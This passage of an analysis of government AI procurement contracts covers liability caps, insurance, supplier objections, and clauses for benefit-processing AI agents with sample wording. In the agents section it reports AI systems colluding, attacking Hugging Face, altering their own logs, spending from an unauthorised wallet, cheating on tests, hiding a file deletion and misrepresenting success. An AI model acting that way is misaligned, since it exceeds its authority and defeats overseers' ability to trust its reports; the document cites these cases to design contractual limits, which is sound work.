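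The supplier's liability also falls if the buyer was partly at fault. Suppose a court decides that the claims agency contributed 40% of the loss because it didn't check a monthly sample. The clause doesn't specify whether to apply the reduction or the cap first. If the reduction comes first, A$30 million falls to A$18 million, which the cap then limits to A$9 million. If the cap comes first, the agency gets 60% of A$9 million, which is A$5.4 million. The first reading seems more natural because the clause links the reduction to the buyer's share in causing the loss, but a drafter could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that specifies the order.

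Clause 12.6 excludes proportionate liability laws as far as the law permits. These laws can limit each wrongdoer's liability to its own share of a loss, so without the clause the claims supplier might pay only 30% and tell the agency to pursue the scanning company for the rest. Clause 12.2 helps a supplier that belongs to a statutory liability scheme, which limits what members of certain professions have to pay. An agency that buys an AI system from an accounting or consulting firm should ask whether the firm belongs to one.

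### Working out who pays the A$30 million

The agency first has to prove a breach. If the contract contains the accuracy term, a sample of claims showing a 2% error rate is enough, because that rate is over the limit. Without such a term, the agency would probably have to show that the supplier was negligent, for example because it started using the scanning service without testing it on a two-page letter.

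If the contract requires the supplier to keep claimants' data complete, a service that drops the second page of every letter probably breaches a data obligation. Such breaches are carved out of the cap, so the supplier could owe the full A$30 million. If the model received both pages but produced a wrong output, no data went missing and the cap probably stays in place. The claimants suffer the same harm in both cases, but the agency's share of the bill is A$21 million higher in the second.

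The agency could also try to use the carve-out for breach of statute. If the supplier's sales team claimed 99% accuracy without any basis, the supplier may have broken the law against misleading conduct. The agency would have a weaker argument if it relied on its own breaches of benefits law. The clause refers to "any breach of any statute" without specifying whose breach, but the supplier would answer that it can't have unlimited liability for decisions the agency made.

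The table assumes that the agency wasn't at fault.

| Situation under the Australian template | Supplier owes | Agency bears |
|---|---|---|
| No breach and no negligence | Nothing | A$30 million |
| Breach, with Item 33 set at one year's price | A$1 million | A$29 million |
| Breach, with Item 33 blank | A$9 million | A$21 million |
| Breach, and a carve-out applies | A$30 million | Nothing, if the supplier can pay |

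The errors cost A$3 million a month, so the default cap covers the first three months of losses and the agency pays for the other seven. If the agency had found the fault after one month, the whole loss would have been within the cap. For this contract, checking a sample of outputs each month is therefore worth more to the agency than a higher cap.

Clause 12.4 requires each party to make reasonable efforts to reduce its losses, so an agency that learned of the errors in March and kept using the system until October might not recover the cost of the later errors.

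### What the EU clauses leave to the main agreement

The European Commission's high-risk clauses do not cap liability or set a general rule for it. The introduction to the 2023 version listed liability as a matter for the main agreement, along with intellectual property, acceptance, payment, delivery times and the applicable law. A buyer that attaches the clauses to a supplier's standard form therefore accepts the supplier's liability cap unless it negotiates a different one.

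Article 18 contains an indemnity that requires the supplier to cover claims by third parties, including regulators, over infringements of "intellectual property rights, data protection rights or equivalent rights" that result from using the system or the supplier's data.

Some wrong outputs may fall under this article. EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and lets people claim compensation for breaches. Someone whose urgent claim was labelled "routine" could argue that the label was inaccurate personal data, and the agency could then ask the supplier to cover the compensation claim. "Equivalent rights" might also include the right not to suffer discrimination, but the phrase's place beside intellectual property and data protection suggests a narrower meaning.

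Article 18 covers only third-party claims, so it wouldn't pay for the agency's own work. If the agency found and corrected the 20,000 errors itself before anybody sued, it would have to rely on the main agreement for almost all of its costs. The indemnity therefore helps least when an agency corrects errors early. A buyer could fix this by extending the article to the reasonable cost of correcting wrong outputs.

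### American and British limits

Paragraph (c) of GSA's March draft made the contractor responsible for its service providers, but the clause contained no accuracy figure and no general promise to pay for wrong outputs. For example, the contractor was responsible if a developer reported an incident late, but not for every mistake the developer's model made.

Decommissioning is the only cost mentioned in the drafts, and it applies only after a termination over the neutrality and truthfulness principles. GSA's March draft set no limit on this cost, and its June draft left a blank for the contracting officer to set the limit as a percentage of the contract's value. If the claims system were a single three-year order, the final clause's 25% cap would be A$750,000, and none of that money would go towards correcting decisions.

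For everything else, an American agency must look to the ordinary purchasing terms. The standard federal clause for commercial products and services, 52.212-4, has long provided in paragraph (p) that the contractor isn't liable for consequential damages from defects in items the government has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. Compensation for claimants would probably count as consequential damages. The agency could demand a repair or a price reduction, but it would bear most of the A$30 million unless it had negotiated an accuracy warranty that expressly covered these costs.

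State and city governments use their own contract terms. A government that adopts the GovAI Coalition's vendor agreement should read it together with its general purchasing conditions, because a strong promise about AI in one document is of little use if another excludes liability for the losses caused by breaking it.

The UK government's standard Core Terms for framework purchases limit each party's liability in a contract year to £5 million or 150% of the estimated yearly charges, whichever is greater, unless the order form sets another figure. For a contract worth £500,000 a year, 150% of the charges is only £750,000, so the cap is £5 million. A fixed minimum suits AI systems better than a multiple of the price alone, because a cheap system can make many expensive decisions. The terms also exclude indirect losses, so a British agency should list the costs of correcting wrong outputs as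 recoverable.

### What model developers accept

The claims supplier will want to recover some of what it pays from the model developer. It could expect to recover little under the standard commercial terms that three large developers had in 2025.

| Developer | Cap on liability | Accuracy of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Amount the customer paid in the 12 months before the event | The customer is responsible for evaluating outputs |
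| Anthropic | Fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months | Customers should check factual claims independently |
| Google Cloud | Fees the customer paid in the 12 months before the event | Warns that generated output may be inaccurate |

All three also offered business customers some protection against copyright claims over outputs, but not against wrong outputs, the risk that matters most to a benefits agency. Copyright claims are rarer, and the developer can reduce the risk through its choice of training data and filters. The harm from a wrong output depends on what the customer uses the model for, and the developer has no control over whether that is writing birthday cards or sorting benefit claims.

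Large government customers can negotiate changes to these terms, and some changes apply automatically. For example, paragraph (u) of the federal commercial clause makes a click-through promise to indemnify the developer unenforceable against the US government. A small supplier has no such protection. The terms also change often, so an agency should ask its supplier for the version that applies to the contract.

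Suppose the claims supplier pays the developer A$100,000 a year, and a change to the model causes the 20,000 errors. The supplier owes the agency A$9 million under the default cap. It can recover at most A$100,000 from the developer, and only if the developer broke a promise, which is unlikely when the terms disclaim accuracy. If the supplier has A$5 million of insurance that covers the loss, it still has to pay about A$3.9 million itself, or nearly four years of revenue from the contract.

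If a carve-out lifts the cap, the supplier owes A$30 million and is A$24.9 million short, which would bankrupt a small company. The agency would then join the other creditors and lose the service. The right to unlimited damages is therefore worth less than it appears when the supplier is small.

### Flow-down and the four roles in the June draft

In its June draft, GSA tried to move some responsibility up the supply chain. According to Crowell & Moring, the draft defined four roles, each with its own supplementary clause.

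| Role | What the company does | In the claims example |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Developer | Designs or trains the underlying model, or makes it available | The model developer |
| LLM System Operator | Hosts and runs the model | The developer or a cloud company |
| LLM System Integrator | Selects the model and configures it for a particular use | The supplier |
| LLM Service Provider | Delivers the finished product to government users | The supplier or a reseller |

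The roles help locate the cause of a failure. The integrator is at fault if the supplier wrote confusing instructions for the model, and the developer is at fault if the model itself got worse.

A contractor could show that it had taken proper care either by passing the terms on to these companies or by getting a written statement from each that it had met the requirements. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement responded that neither would work, because large developers sell on fixed terms that leave no room for terms passed on by a customer, and they don't sign statements for individual contracts.

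GSA dropped the four roles from the final clause and tied the flow-down to government data instead. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the contractor must use best efforts to check its subcontractors, and it shows compliance through flow-downs, statements from subcontractors and records of its checks. Will reports that contractors don't have to pass the rules on foreign control down to fully open models, whose code and data are public, but that this exception doesn't cover models with only public weights.

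A flow-down passes the supplier's duties on to the developer, but it doesn't necessarily make the developer liable for the full loss if it breaches them. A developer could accept every GSA term on data handling and still cap its liability at one year's fees. The supplier would then have a good claim for breach but recover no more than A$100,000. A drafter who wants the developer to share the loss needs to ask for a higher cap in the developer's contract as well as the flow-down.

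### Insurance

Technology suppliers usually carry professional indemnity insurance, which pays when a customer suffers a loss from the supplier's mistakes. An agency often asks only for a certificate showing the policy's limit, but a policy with a limit of A$5 million can pay much less than that.

The limit on a supplier's insurance may apply to all claims in a year combined. If ten agencies use the same system for processing claims and the same fault affects them all, a A$5 million limit provides an average of A$500,000 each. Many policies also exclude liability that the supplier has only because it agreed to it in a contract, which could include a generous indemnity. Policies often cover only claims made while they are in force, so the supplier has to keep renewing its policy after the contract ends to be covered for later claims.

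Some insurers have also started to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. General liability policies are different from professional indemnity policies, but an agency should read the exclusions in both. Other insurers cover AI specifically. Munich Re, for example, has offered policies that pay out if a model performs worse than promised. Such a policy and the agency's contract both need a measurable standard of performance, so they could use the same figure.

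### Michigan's unemployment system

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, and the state collected money from people's wages and tax refunds.

Estimates of how many people the system wrongly accused vary, partly because they cover different cases. A state review found that about 21,000 (93%) of the 22,427 accusations the system made on its own were wrong. The more common figure of 40,000 or more includes cases in which staff played some part. Most sources put the system's price at about $47 million.

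Michigan paid for the errors, refunding about $21 million after reviewing the cases. In 2022 the state's highest court allowed people to sue the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state then agreed to a $20 million settlement. The two payments total about $41 million, nearly as much as the system cost. They didn't compensate everyone in full, since some people had gone bankrupt or lost their homes while they waited.

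A separate federal lawsuit named officials and companies that had worked on MiDAS. It ended in 2023, when an appeals court upheld judgment for the remaining defendants. The people accused through MiDAS had no contract with the companies, which made it harder to hold the companies liable.

Michigan had a contract, but it lacked the testing and audit terms that Kim and Kesari looked for, so the state had few promises to enforce. The state had also chosen to issue accusations automatically, without human review, and a supplier would have cited that choice to reduce its share of the liability. An agency that bought a sorting system and treated its labels as decisions would face the same problem.

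### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The department had paid about A$440,000 for a review of the system that automatically penalises people on unemployment payments who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July.

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. The firm repaid the final instalment of its fee, later reported as about A$98,000, or 22% of the price. The department said the report's findings and recommendations hadn't changed.

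The supplier, Deloitte, paid quickly in this case. The mistakes were easy to prove, because anyone could look up a reference and find that it didn't exist. Deloitte had written the report itself, so it couldn't blame the customer's data or settings. It also had a reputation with other government clients to protect, and the sum was small for a firm of its size.

But a refund is limited to the price, so it works only when the price is close to the loss. If the claims supplier had refunded the same share of its A$3 million, the agency would have received about A$670,000 towards a bill of A$30 million. If a department had cut off people's payments because of an invented court judgment, a refund of the consultant's fee wouldn't have covered the harm either.

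### What product liability law adds

People who suffer harm can sometimes claim from a manufacturer without having a contract with it. The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems used through the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market after that date.

Under the directive, a person can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work. They must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses. A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability towards the injured person.

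A benefit that arrives three weeks late usually causes none of the listed kinds of harm. A family that borrowed at high interest has suffered a purely financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover. Discrimination alone isn't enough either. A claimant who developed diagnosed depression might have a claim, although the software company would argue that the agency's decision caused it. The agency couldn't use the directive to recover its A$30 million, because only individuals can claim.

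A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI liability directive, would have addressed the problem more directly. It was meant to help people who sued over harm from AI under national rules on fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. The contract and national law therefore still determine who pays for most wrong benefit decisions in the EU.

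### Suppliers' objections and the replies

Suppliers mainly object to being liable for what they can't control. The Coalition argued that neutrality and accuracy depend largely on the developer's training data and model weights, so a company that had configured everything correctly could still be liable for the developer's model. It asked GSA for a safe harbour, under which a contractor wouldn't be liable if a developer refused to change its terms or hand over information.

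This objection has some force for a small company with no bargaining power. But under the safe harbour, nobody would be liable to the government for the developer's mistakes. A fairer version would protect the supplier only for refusals it disclosed before signing, when the agency could still choose another product.

The Coalition also objected to the June draft's requirement that a model "must be truthful", because every language model sometimes makes factual errors. The objection seems right, because the government can't use a duty that every supplier will breach to tell good suppliers from bad, and a cautious company would either stay away or charge more to cover the risk. An agreed maximum error rate would have met the objection and given the agency a standard it could enforce, unlike GSA's eventual "reasonable efforts" wording.

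The Coalition objected to the blank percentage for decommissioning costs because bidders can't price a risk if they don't know its size. It asked for a standard cap and a fixed period, such as 30 or 60 days, to correct a problem before liability began. GSA accepted part of the argument when it set the 25% cap. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, notes that the final language includes changes some industry groups had requested.

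Unlimited liability would probably reduce competition for little benefit. The largest companies could afford to accept it, and careless small ones might sign without reading the terms, but more careful small companies would withdraw. Capping liability at an amount the supplier can insure is more likely to result in an actual payment.

The Coalition's most useful suggestion was that GSA should negotiate with the large developers itself and publish a list of those that accept government terms. A central purchasing body has far more leverage than a supplier with one A$1 million contract. If such a body negotiated a higher liability cap for government work, every supplier that built on those developers' models would benefit.

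### A liability term for the claims system

The following term could go in Item 10 of a contract based on the Australian template.

1. The Seller is liable for the acts and omissions of the model developer, and of any other company whose software or services the AI System uses, as if they were its own.
2. If the AI System fails an accuracy limit, the Seller must pay the Buyer's reasonable costs of finding and rechecking affected claims, correcting decisions, notifying claimants and compensating them.
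3. The Seller's liability under paragraph 2 is limited to A$15 million in total. This limit is separate from the one in Item 33, and the exceptions in clause 12.1.2 apply to it.
4. If the Buyer misses a monthly accuracy check, the Seller must pay only half the cost of errors made after the date when that check would have revealed the problem.
5. The Seller must hold at least A$15 million of insurance that covers wrong outputs from AI, during the Contract and for three years afterwards. It must give the Buyer the policy's limits and exclusions each year, and tell the Buyer if other claims reduce the available cover below A$10 million.
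6. Before signing, the Seller must give the Buyer the model developer's terms on liability and accuracy.
7. This term prevails over clauses 12.1.1 and 12.3.3.

Paragraph 2 requires only that an accuracy limit was missed, so the agency doesn't have to prove negligence or find out whether the scanner or the model caused the failure. The agency still has to show that its costs were reasonable, which is easier if it records the time its staff spend on each claim.

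Under paragraph 4, an agency that never checked a sample would recover the full A$3 million for the first month and half of the remaining A$27 million. That adds up to A$16.5 million, which the limit reduces to A$15 million. The agency would bear the other A$15 million, so it would still have a strong reason to check samples. The supplier would also get some protection from a customer that ignores obvious errors.

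A supplier that earns A$1 million a year may not be able to buy A$15 million of cover, or the premium may take most of its profit. The agency could offer to pay the extra premium. If that came to A$50,000 a year, the contract price would rise by 5%, or about four cents a claim. If no insurer will cover the system at a reasonable price, the risk is probably high, and the agency could start with a smaller group of claims or have its own staff do more of the sorting.

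## Adapting the clauses for AI agents

So far the claims system has only labeled claims, and an assessor has decided what to do next. Suppose the agency turns it into an AI agent that reads each claim and takes one action itself. Many of the 100,000 monthly claims come from people renewing a benefit they already receive. The agent usually sends a letter, but on a normal day it also suspends about 165 payments and starts recovering about 33 debts.

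An assessor could correct a wrong label before it affected anyone, but if the agent wrongly suspends a payment on Wednesday, a family expecting money on Thursday doesn't get it.

### Whether an unauthorised action is an incident

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates erroneous actions from unauthorised ones. An agent that is allowed to suspend payments makes an error if it suspends the wrong one. An agent that starts recovering a debt without the required approval exceeds its authority, even if the person owes the money.

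The Australian template defines an AI Incident by harm, so the definition covers the wrongly suspended payment but perhaps not the genuine debt. The genuine debt case is probably still a hazard, because the agent could skip the same approval for somebody who owes nothing. The template's optional trigger for unintended behaviour covers this case more clearly, so a buyer of an agent should keep it.

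The GSA drafts produce roughly the reverse result. An agent's use of an account nobody had given it would fit their security definition much better than a wrong label does, because it would probably violate an acceptable use policy. A wrongly suspended payment probably wouldn't fit, because the agent had permission to suspend payments. Under the EU clauses, the supplier's duty to tell the buyer depends partly on the intended purpose the parties wrote in Annex B.

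Under any of these texts, it is hard to show that an action was unauthorised unless somebody has written down what the agent may do. If an engineer set the agent up with a senior official's login, the supplier could argue that the agent was authorised to do anything that official could do.

### What a halt leaves behind

Suppose that at 2pm the agent wrongly concludes that a claimant has a job. It suspends the payment, orders a letter from a printing company and refers a debt to a collection agency. At 2.30pm the duty officer notices a problem and uses the circuit breaker. The agent stops, but the payment stays suspended, the printing company posts the letter and the collection agency phones the claimant the next morning.

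Halting the agent can even make matters worse. It might have been due to restore 40 suspended payments that night, after reading the claimants' newly uploaded payslips. Once it stops, those 40 people have to wait until an official looks at their files.

Clause 38.4 of the Australian template requires the supplier to stop the system, but stopping it doesn't reverse what it has already done. The duty to repair faults doesn't clearly help either, because a supplier can repair the agent without restoring anybody's payment. A buyer using the EU clauses could define "safe state" in Annex F to mean that no suspension continues unless an official has confirmed it. The term "intervention" in GSA's March draft is too vague to establish whether it includes reversing an agent's actions.

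Some actions are also much easier to reverse than others. IMDA lists reversibility among the factors that determine how risky an agent is, and notes that a change is harder to undo if it triggers obligations elsewhere. The agency can restore a payment in minutes, but it can't undo the effect on a claimant of reading a letter that accuses them of owing A$6,000.

### New tools and permissions

Giving the agent access to tax records, even with the same model and instructions, is probably an "enhancement" under clause 32.5 of the Australian template, so the notice period and repeat tests would apply if the supplier made the change. No notice or repeat testing is required if the agency's own administrator grants the access by ticking a box.

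GSA's March draft required notice within seven days of identifying a change that materially "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" affecting lawful use or the quality of outputs. Removing an approval step seems to qualify. Adding a tool might not, since it expands what the agent can do without removing any constraint. In either case, the agent could process about 23,000 claims in those seven days.

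Under the EU clauses, giving a sorting system a tool that lets it start debt recovery would probably change the system's intended purpose, and so count as a substantial modification if the supplier hadn't planned for it. Adding a tool that serves the existing purpose probably wouldn't count as one.

IMDA's approach is better for agents. It suggests that modifying a tool should trigger a review, and that a change in the agent's autonomy, like a new model, may need a full review. Someone could raise the largest debt the agent may pursue from A$500 to A$5,000 by changing one number in a settings file, and this might affect claimants more than replacing the model would.

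### Actions through other companies' services

The printing company and the collection agency do what the agent orders. If an order is wrong, the printer that posts the letter has still performed its contract, so the public agency has to seek compensation from the AI supplier.

If the supplier hired the printer, the printer is probably its subcontractor. If the agency hired the printer, the supplier has no responsibility for the printer's own mistakes, and the two companies may blame each other when a letter goes to the wrong address. GSA's March draft makes the contractor responsible for service providers, but this wouldn't cover the printer, which doesn't provide, operate or license an AI system.

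That draft also defines data outputs to include any "output or action produced by the AI System", and gives the government ownership of all of them. Owning an agent's action, such as the suspension of a payment, means very little, and it doesn't decide who pays if the action was a mistake. But the contractor must provide tools for exporting government data, so the agency would have a good argument for getting the records of what the agent did.

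Responsibility becomes harder to trace when the other company also uses an agent. The collector's agent might accept a referral and set up a repayment plan before any person sees the case. According to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026), the Australian government commissioned the Gradient Institute, a research body, to study agents that interact across organisations, and the country's AI Safety Institute released the study as its first publication.

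In IMDA's case studies, the drug maker MSD restricts agents built into its vendors' software to the vendor's own product by default. The claims agency could similarly let the agent prepare a referral and have an official send it.

### Whether the agency is bound by what the agent does

In law, an agent is a person who acts for somebody else, and software isn't a person. Courts and tribunals have generally treated software as a tool of the organisation that uses it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice on bereavement fares. It rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

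The effect on claimants depends on public law. Australian social security law allows computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the department head's own, so if the agent suspended a payment, the suspension would probably stand until someone overturned it.

A promise in a letter is less certain to be binding. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to accept a lump sum in settlement of his tax debt, including interest. An Australian appeals court held by a majority that the tax office hadn't made a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. A court might reach the same conclusion about a letter from the agent waiving a claimant's debt, depending on the applicable law.

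For businesses, Australia's Electronic Transactions Act provides that a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. The US government has more protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947) that people who deal with the government take the risk that its representative lacks authority. A printer with a US federal customer would therefore have its own reason to ask what the customer's agent may order.

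The supply contract can't reduce what the agency owes claimants. It can only determine how much the agency recovers from the supplier afterwards.

### How speed changes the reporting clock

The table assumes that the agent handles about 3,300 claims a day and takes the wrong action on 2% of them.

| Time before the agency learns of the fault | Claims handled | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 560 | 11 |
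| 24 hours | 3,300 | 67 |
| 72 hours | 10,000 | 200 |
| 12 days | 40,000 | 800 |
| 67 days | 220,000 | 4,500 |

If the errors are spread evenly, only about 10 of the 200 wrong actions in the 72-hour row are suspended payments, and most of the others are letters. But if the errors happen because the agent misreads payslips, all 200 could be suspensions.

Claims also arrive at a limited rate, but an agent can act without waiting for them. If somebody asked it to recheck 600,000 current recipients overnight, a 2% error rate would mean 12,000 wrong actions.

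The 72-hour reporting period in the GSA drafts starts at discovery, and two sets of events in 2026 suggest that discovery may take much longer than reporting. In the first, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

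*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says the main activity in the attack began on 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI would easily have met a 72-hour deadline counted from 20 July, even though the main activity had begun 12 days earlier.

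None of the agents raised the alarm, and only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

The second set of events is a list of 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October, in which its models ignored instructions or did things nobody had authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In the case most like that of the claims agent, a model under test made a payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September, at least 67 days later.

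These cases come from a developer's internal work, sometimes without the safeguards of its public products, so they don't show how often a benefits agent would misbehave. The agency would also get warnings that OpenAI didn't, because people whose payments stop tend to phone, but it would hear much less about debts that people paid without arguing.

The cases show that a contract shouldn't rely on the agent to report itself or keep its own records. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face case worked on altering the logs of their actions, according to Forlini. In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

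Other laws help little with reporting, at least in the United States. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the country's AI transparency laws so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". OpenAI has announced a reporting framework, but it is voluntary, so agencies can't enforce it.

### What cheating rates can tell a buyer

Buyers can now compare how often models misbehave in one set of tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record from the security startup Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models, with rates reported in December 2026 ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

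Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A claims agent with a target for clearing its backlog might similarly close claims that it should have investigated.

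These rates don't predict how often an agent would cheat in an agency's daily work. Multiplying them by 3,300 claims gives about 26 cases of cheating a day for the best model and 2,070 for the worst, but Gray Swan chose its scenarios to find out whether agents cheat, and a routine claim may offer no opportunity to. The average also gives each scenario equal weight, while an agency's work may resemble only one or two of them. The supplier's own limits and checks should lower the rate, but a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than at work.

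Evidence from real use is scarcer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them, with severe evasion of monitoring about as common. These agents wrote software, so the figures don't transfer directly to benefits either.

The test results are still useful for choosing between suppliers, because a nearly eightyfold difference is unlikely to be due only to the choice of scenarios. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that cheating on small tasks is a warning about bigger ones. That is plausible, but the test doesn't measure it. The agency could ask each bidder which model and version it uses, then run its own test on old claims, including some that the agent could clear faster by breaking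 a rule.

### Government guidance on agents

Most of the government texts on agents contain no wording that a buyer can paste into a contract.

Singapore published the first version of its framework on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The May version takes account of feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA doesn't supply clauses, but it advises organisations to settle in their contracts who is responsible for what, and mentions security, performance guarantees and data protection. If gaps remain, it advises them to reconsider whether the deployment is worth the risk.

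Australia added agents to its AI technical standard in June. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) announced that agencies should be able to monitor agents in real time and pause or stop them. The DTA presents its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* as best practice guidance, but says agencies "must" meet some of the criteria. Under the DTA's *Whole of AI lifecycle* statements, agencies must make a human accountable for the agent's decisions, for example by enabling people to intervene in irreversible actions. The DTA's *Design* statements list automatic rollbacks, kill switches and approvals for high-impact tools.

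The same agency publishes the Australian contract template, but the addendum has no matching clauses. An official who follows the addendum would have to turn each criterion into a duty for the supplier.

The United States has little contract wording on AI agents. GSA's drafts mention agentic processes only in the duty to record a system's steps, and don't limit what an agent may do. Memorandum M-25-21, on high-impact AI, would cover many AI agents that handle benefits, but its instructions are for agencies.

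The UK government's *AI Playbook* (2025) tells officials to keep meaningful human control at the right stages and to involve their commercial colleagues from the start. It is guidance for departments and does not set terms for suppliers.

Singapore's framework is probably the most useful of these for a drafter, because its case studies describe limits that organisations have set. The software company Dayos scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, needs an engineer's approval for 30% and isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10%. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, gives its payroll agent a maximum total for each month's salaries, and a separate system blocks any action outside the agent's authority.

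In another case study, closer to the claims example, Google and Singapore government bodies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application didn't need. A contract should therefore limit the data an agent may send as well as the actions it may take.

### Ranking the gaps

| Gap | Likely harm | Speed | Reversible? | Does other law fill it? | Can the buyer fix it by contract? |
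|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No limit on what the agent does or how often | Very high | Minutes | Partly | Hardly | Yes |
| 2. No duty to reverse actions | High | Grows every day | Less so as time passes | Partly, through individual appeals | Mostly |
| 3. Late discovery and no independent log | High | Weeks or months | Lost records are gone | Partly, in the EU from December 2027 | Yes |
| 4. Other companies carry on after a halt | Medium to high | Hours or days | Hard after a collector has called | Partly, through debt collection law | Partly, since those companies must agree |
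| 5. New tools and permissions without notice | Depends on the tool | Immediate | The permission is, its effects may not be | Hardly | Yes |
| 6. Doubt about whether the agency is bound | Low to medium | Slow | Usually | Mostly | Only between the agency and the supplier |

Limits come first because they work before anybody notices a problem. Suppose a fault makes the agent suspend every payment it handles, stopping 10,000 payments over 72 hours. A limit of 200 suspensions a day would reduce that to 600, about the same as discovering the fault and stopping the agent within four hours. If nobody noticed for 12 days, the limit would hold the total to 2,400 instead of 40,000. The ranking is a judgement, and there is also a reasonable case for putting logs first, because nobody can reverse an action they can't find.

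The fifth gap would rank higher if the first were still open, but once a contract lists the permitted actions and tools, any new tool needs the buyer's agreement.

The order of priority changes for a buyer whose agent only drafts text, such as letters that an official reads before sending. The agent can't suspend 10,000 payments, and there is little to reverse because the official can delete a bad draft. Clauses on limits, reversal and notice to other companies therefore matter least. The main risk is that the official will miss an error in a draft, which the earlier terms on accuracy and oversight already address.

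The fifth gap matters most for this buyer. The vendor might add a "send automatically" button in a routine update, and a busy official might press it. The drafting tool would then be an agent with no limits, under a contract not written for one. A buyer of a drafting tool could therefore skip most of the wording below but should keep paragraphs 1 and 7, with drafting as the only item on the list.

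### Sample wording for the claims agent

The following term could go in Item 10 of a contract based on the Australian template, alongside the terms on reporting, stopping and changes.

1. The AI System may only send letters from the Buyer's approved list, suspend a payment for up to 14 days and propose debt recovery. It may use only the tools, accounts and data listed in the Statement of Requirement. Anything else it does is an Unauthorised Action and an AI Incident.
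2. Debt recovery may start only after an official approves it. If nobody responds, the AI System must not act.
3. In any day the AI System may suspend no more than 200 payments, worth no more than A$160,000 in total, and spend no more than A$6,000 on other companies' services. Software outside the AI model must enforce these limits and the limits in paragraphs 1 and 2. Any remaining claims go to the Buyer's assessors.
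4. When the Buyer stops the AI System, the Seller must cancel every unfinished action and, within four hours, give the Buyer a list of all actions taken in the previous 30 days. The Seller must reverse any action on the list that the Buyer selects within one Business Day, or give the Buyer whatever it needs to do so.
5. A system that the AI System cannot alter must record each action, its time, the claim number, the tool and account used, any approval and the software versions. The Buyer must have a live copy. The system must alert the Buyer's duty officer within five minutes of an Unauthorised Action or an attempt to exceed a limit.
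6. Before the AI System places orders with another company, the Seller must tell that company in writing what the AI System may order. When the Buyer stops the AI System, the Seller must tell each such company within one hour to hold unfinished orders.
7. A new tool, account or permission, or a higher limit, requires the Buyer's written approval and is a Change.

The limits in paragraph 3 are based on normal use. The agent suspends about 165 payments a day, so a limit of 200 leaves some room. The A$160,000 limit covers 200 payments, assuming an average payment of A$800. If a letter costs A$1.50, the A$6,000 limit covers 4,000 letters. Suppliers may complain that the agent will hit its limits on busy days, such as after a flood. Under paragraph 7, an official can raise a limit for a day after finding out why so many payments need suspending.

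Paragraph 3 keeps the limits outside the model because a model might not follow an instruction. IMDA likewise prefers to block an agent's access to a tool rather than tell the agent not to use it.

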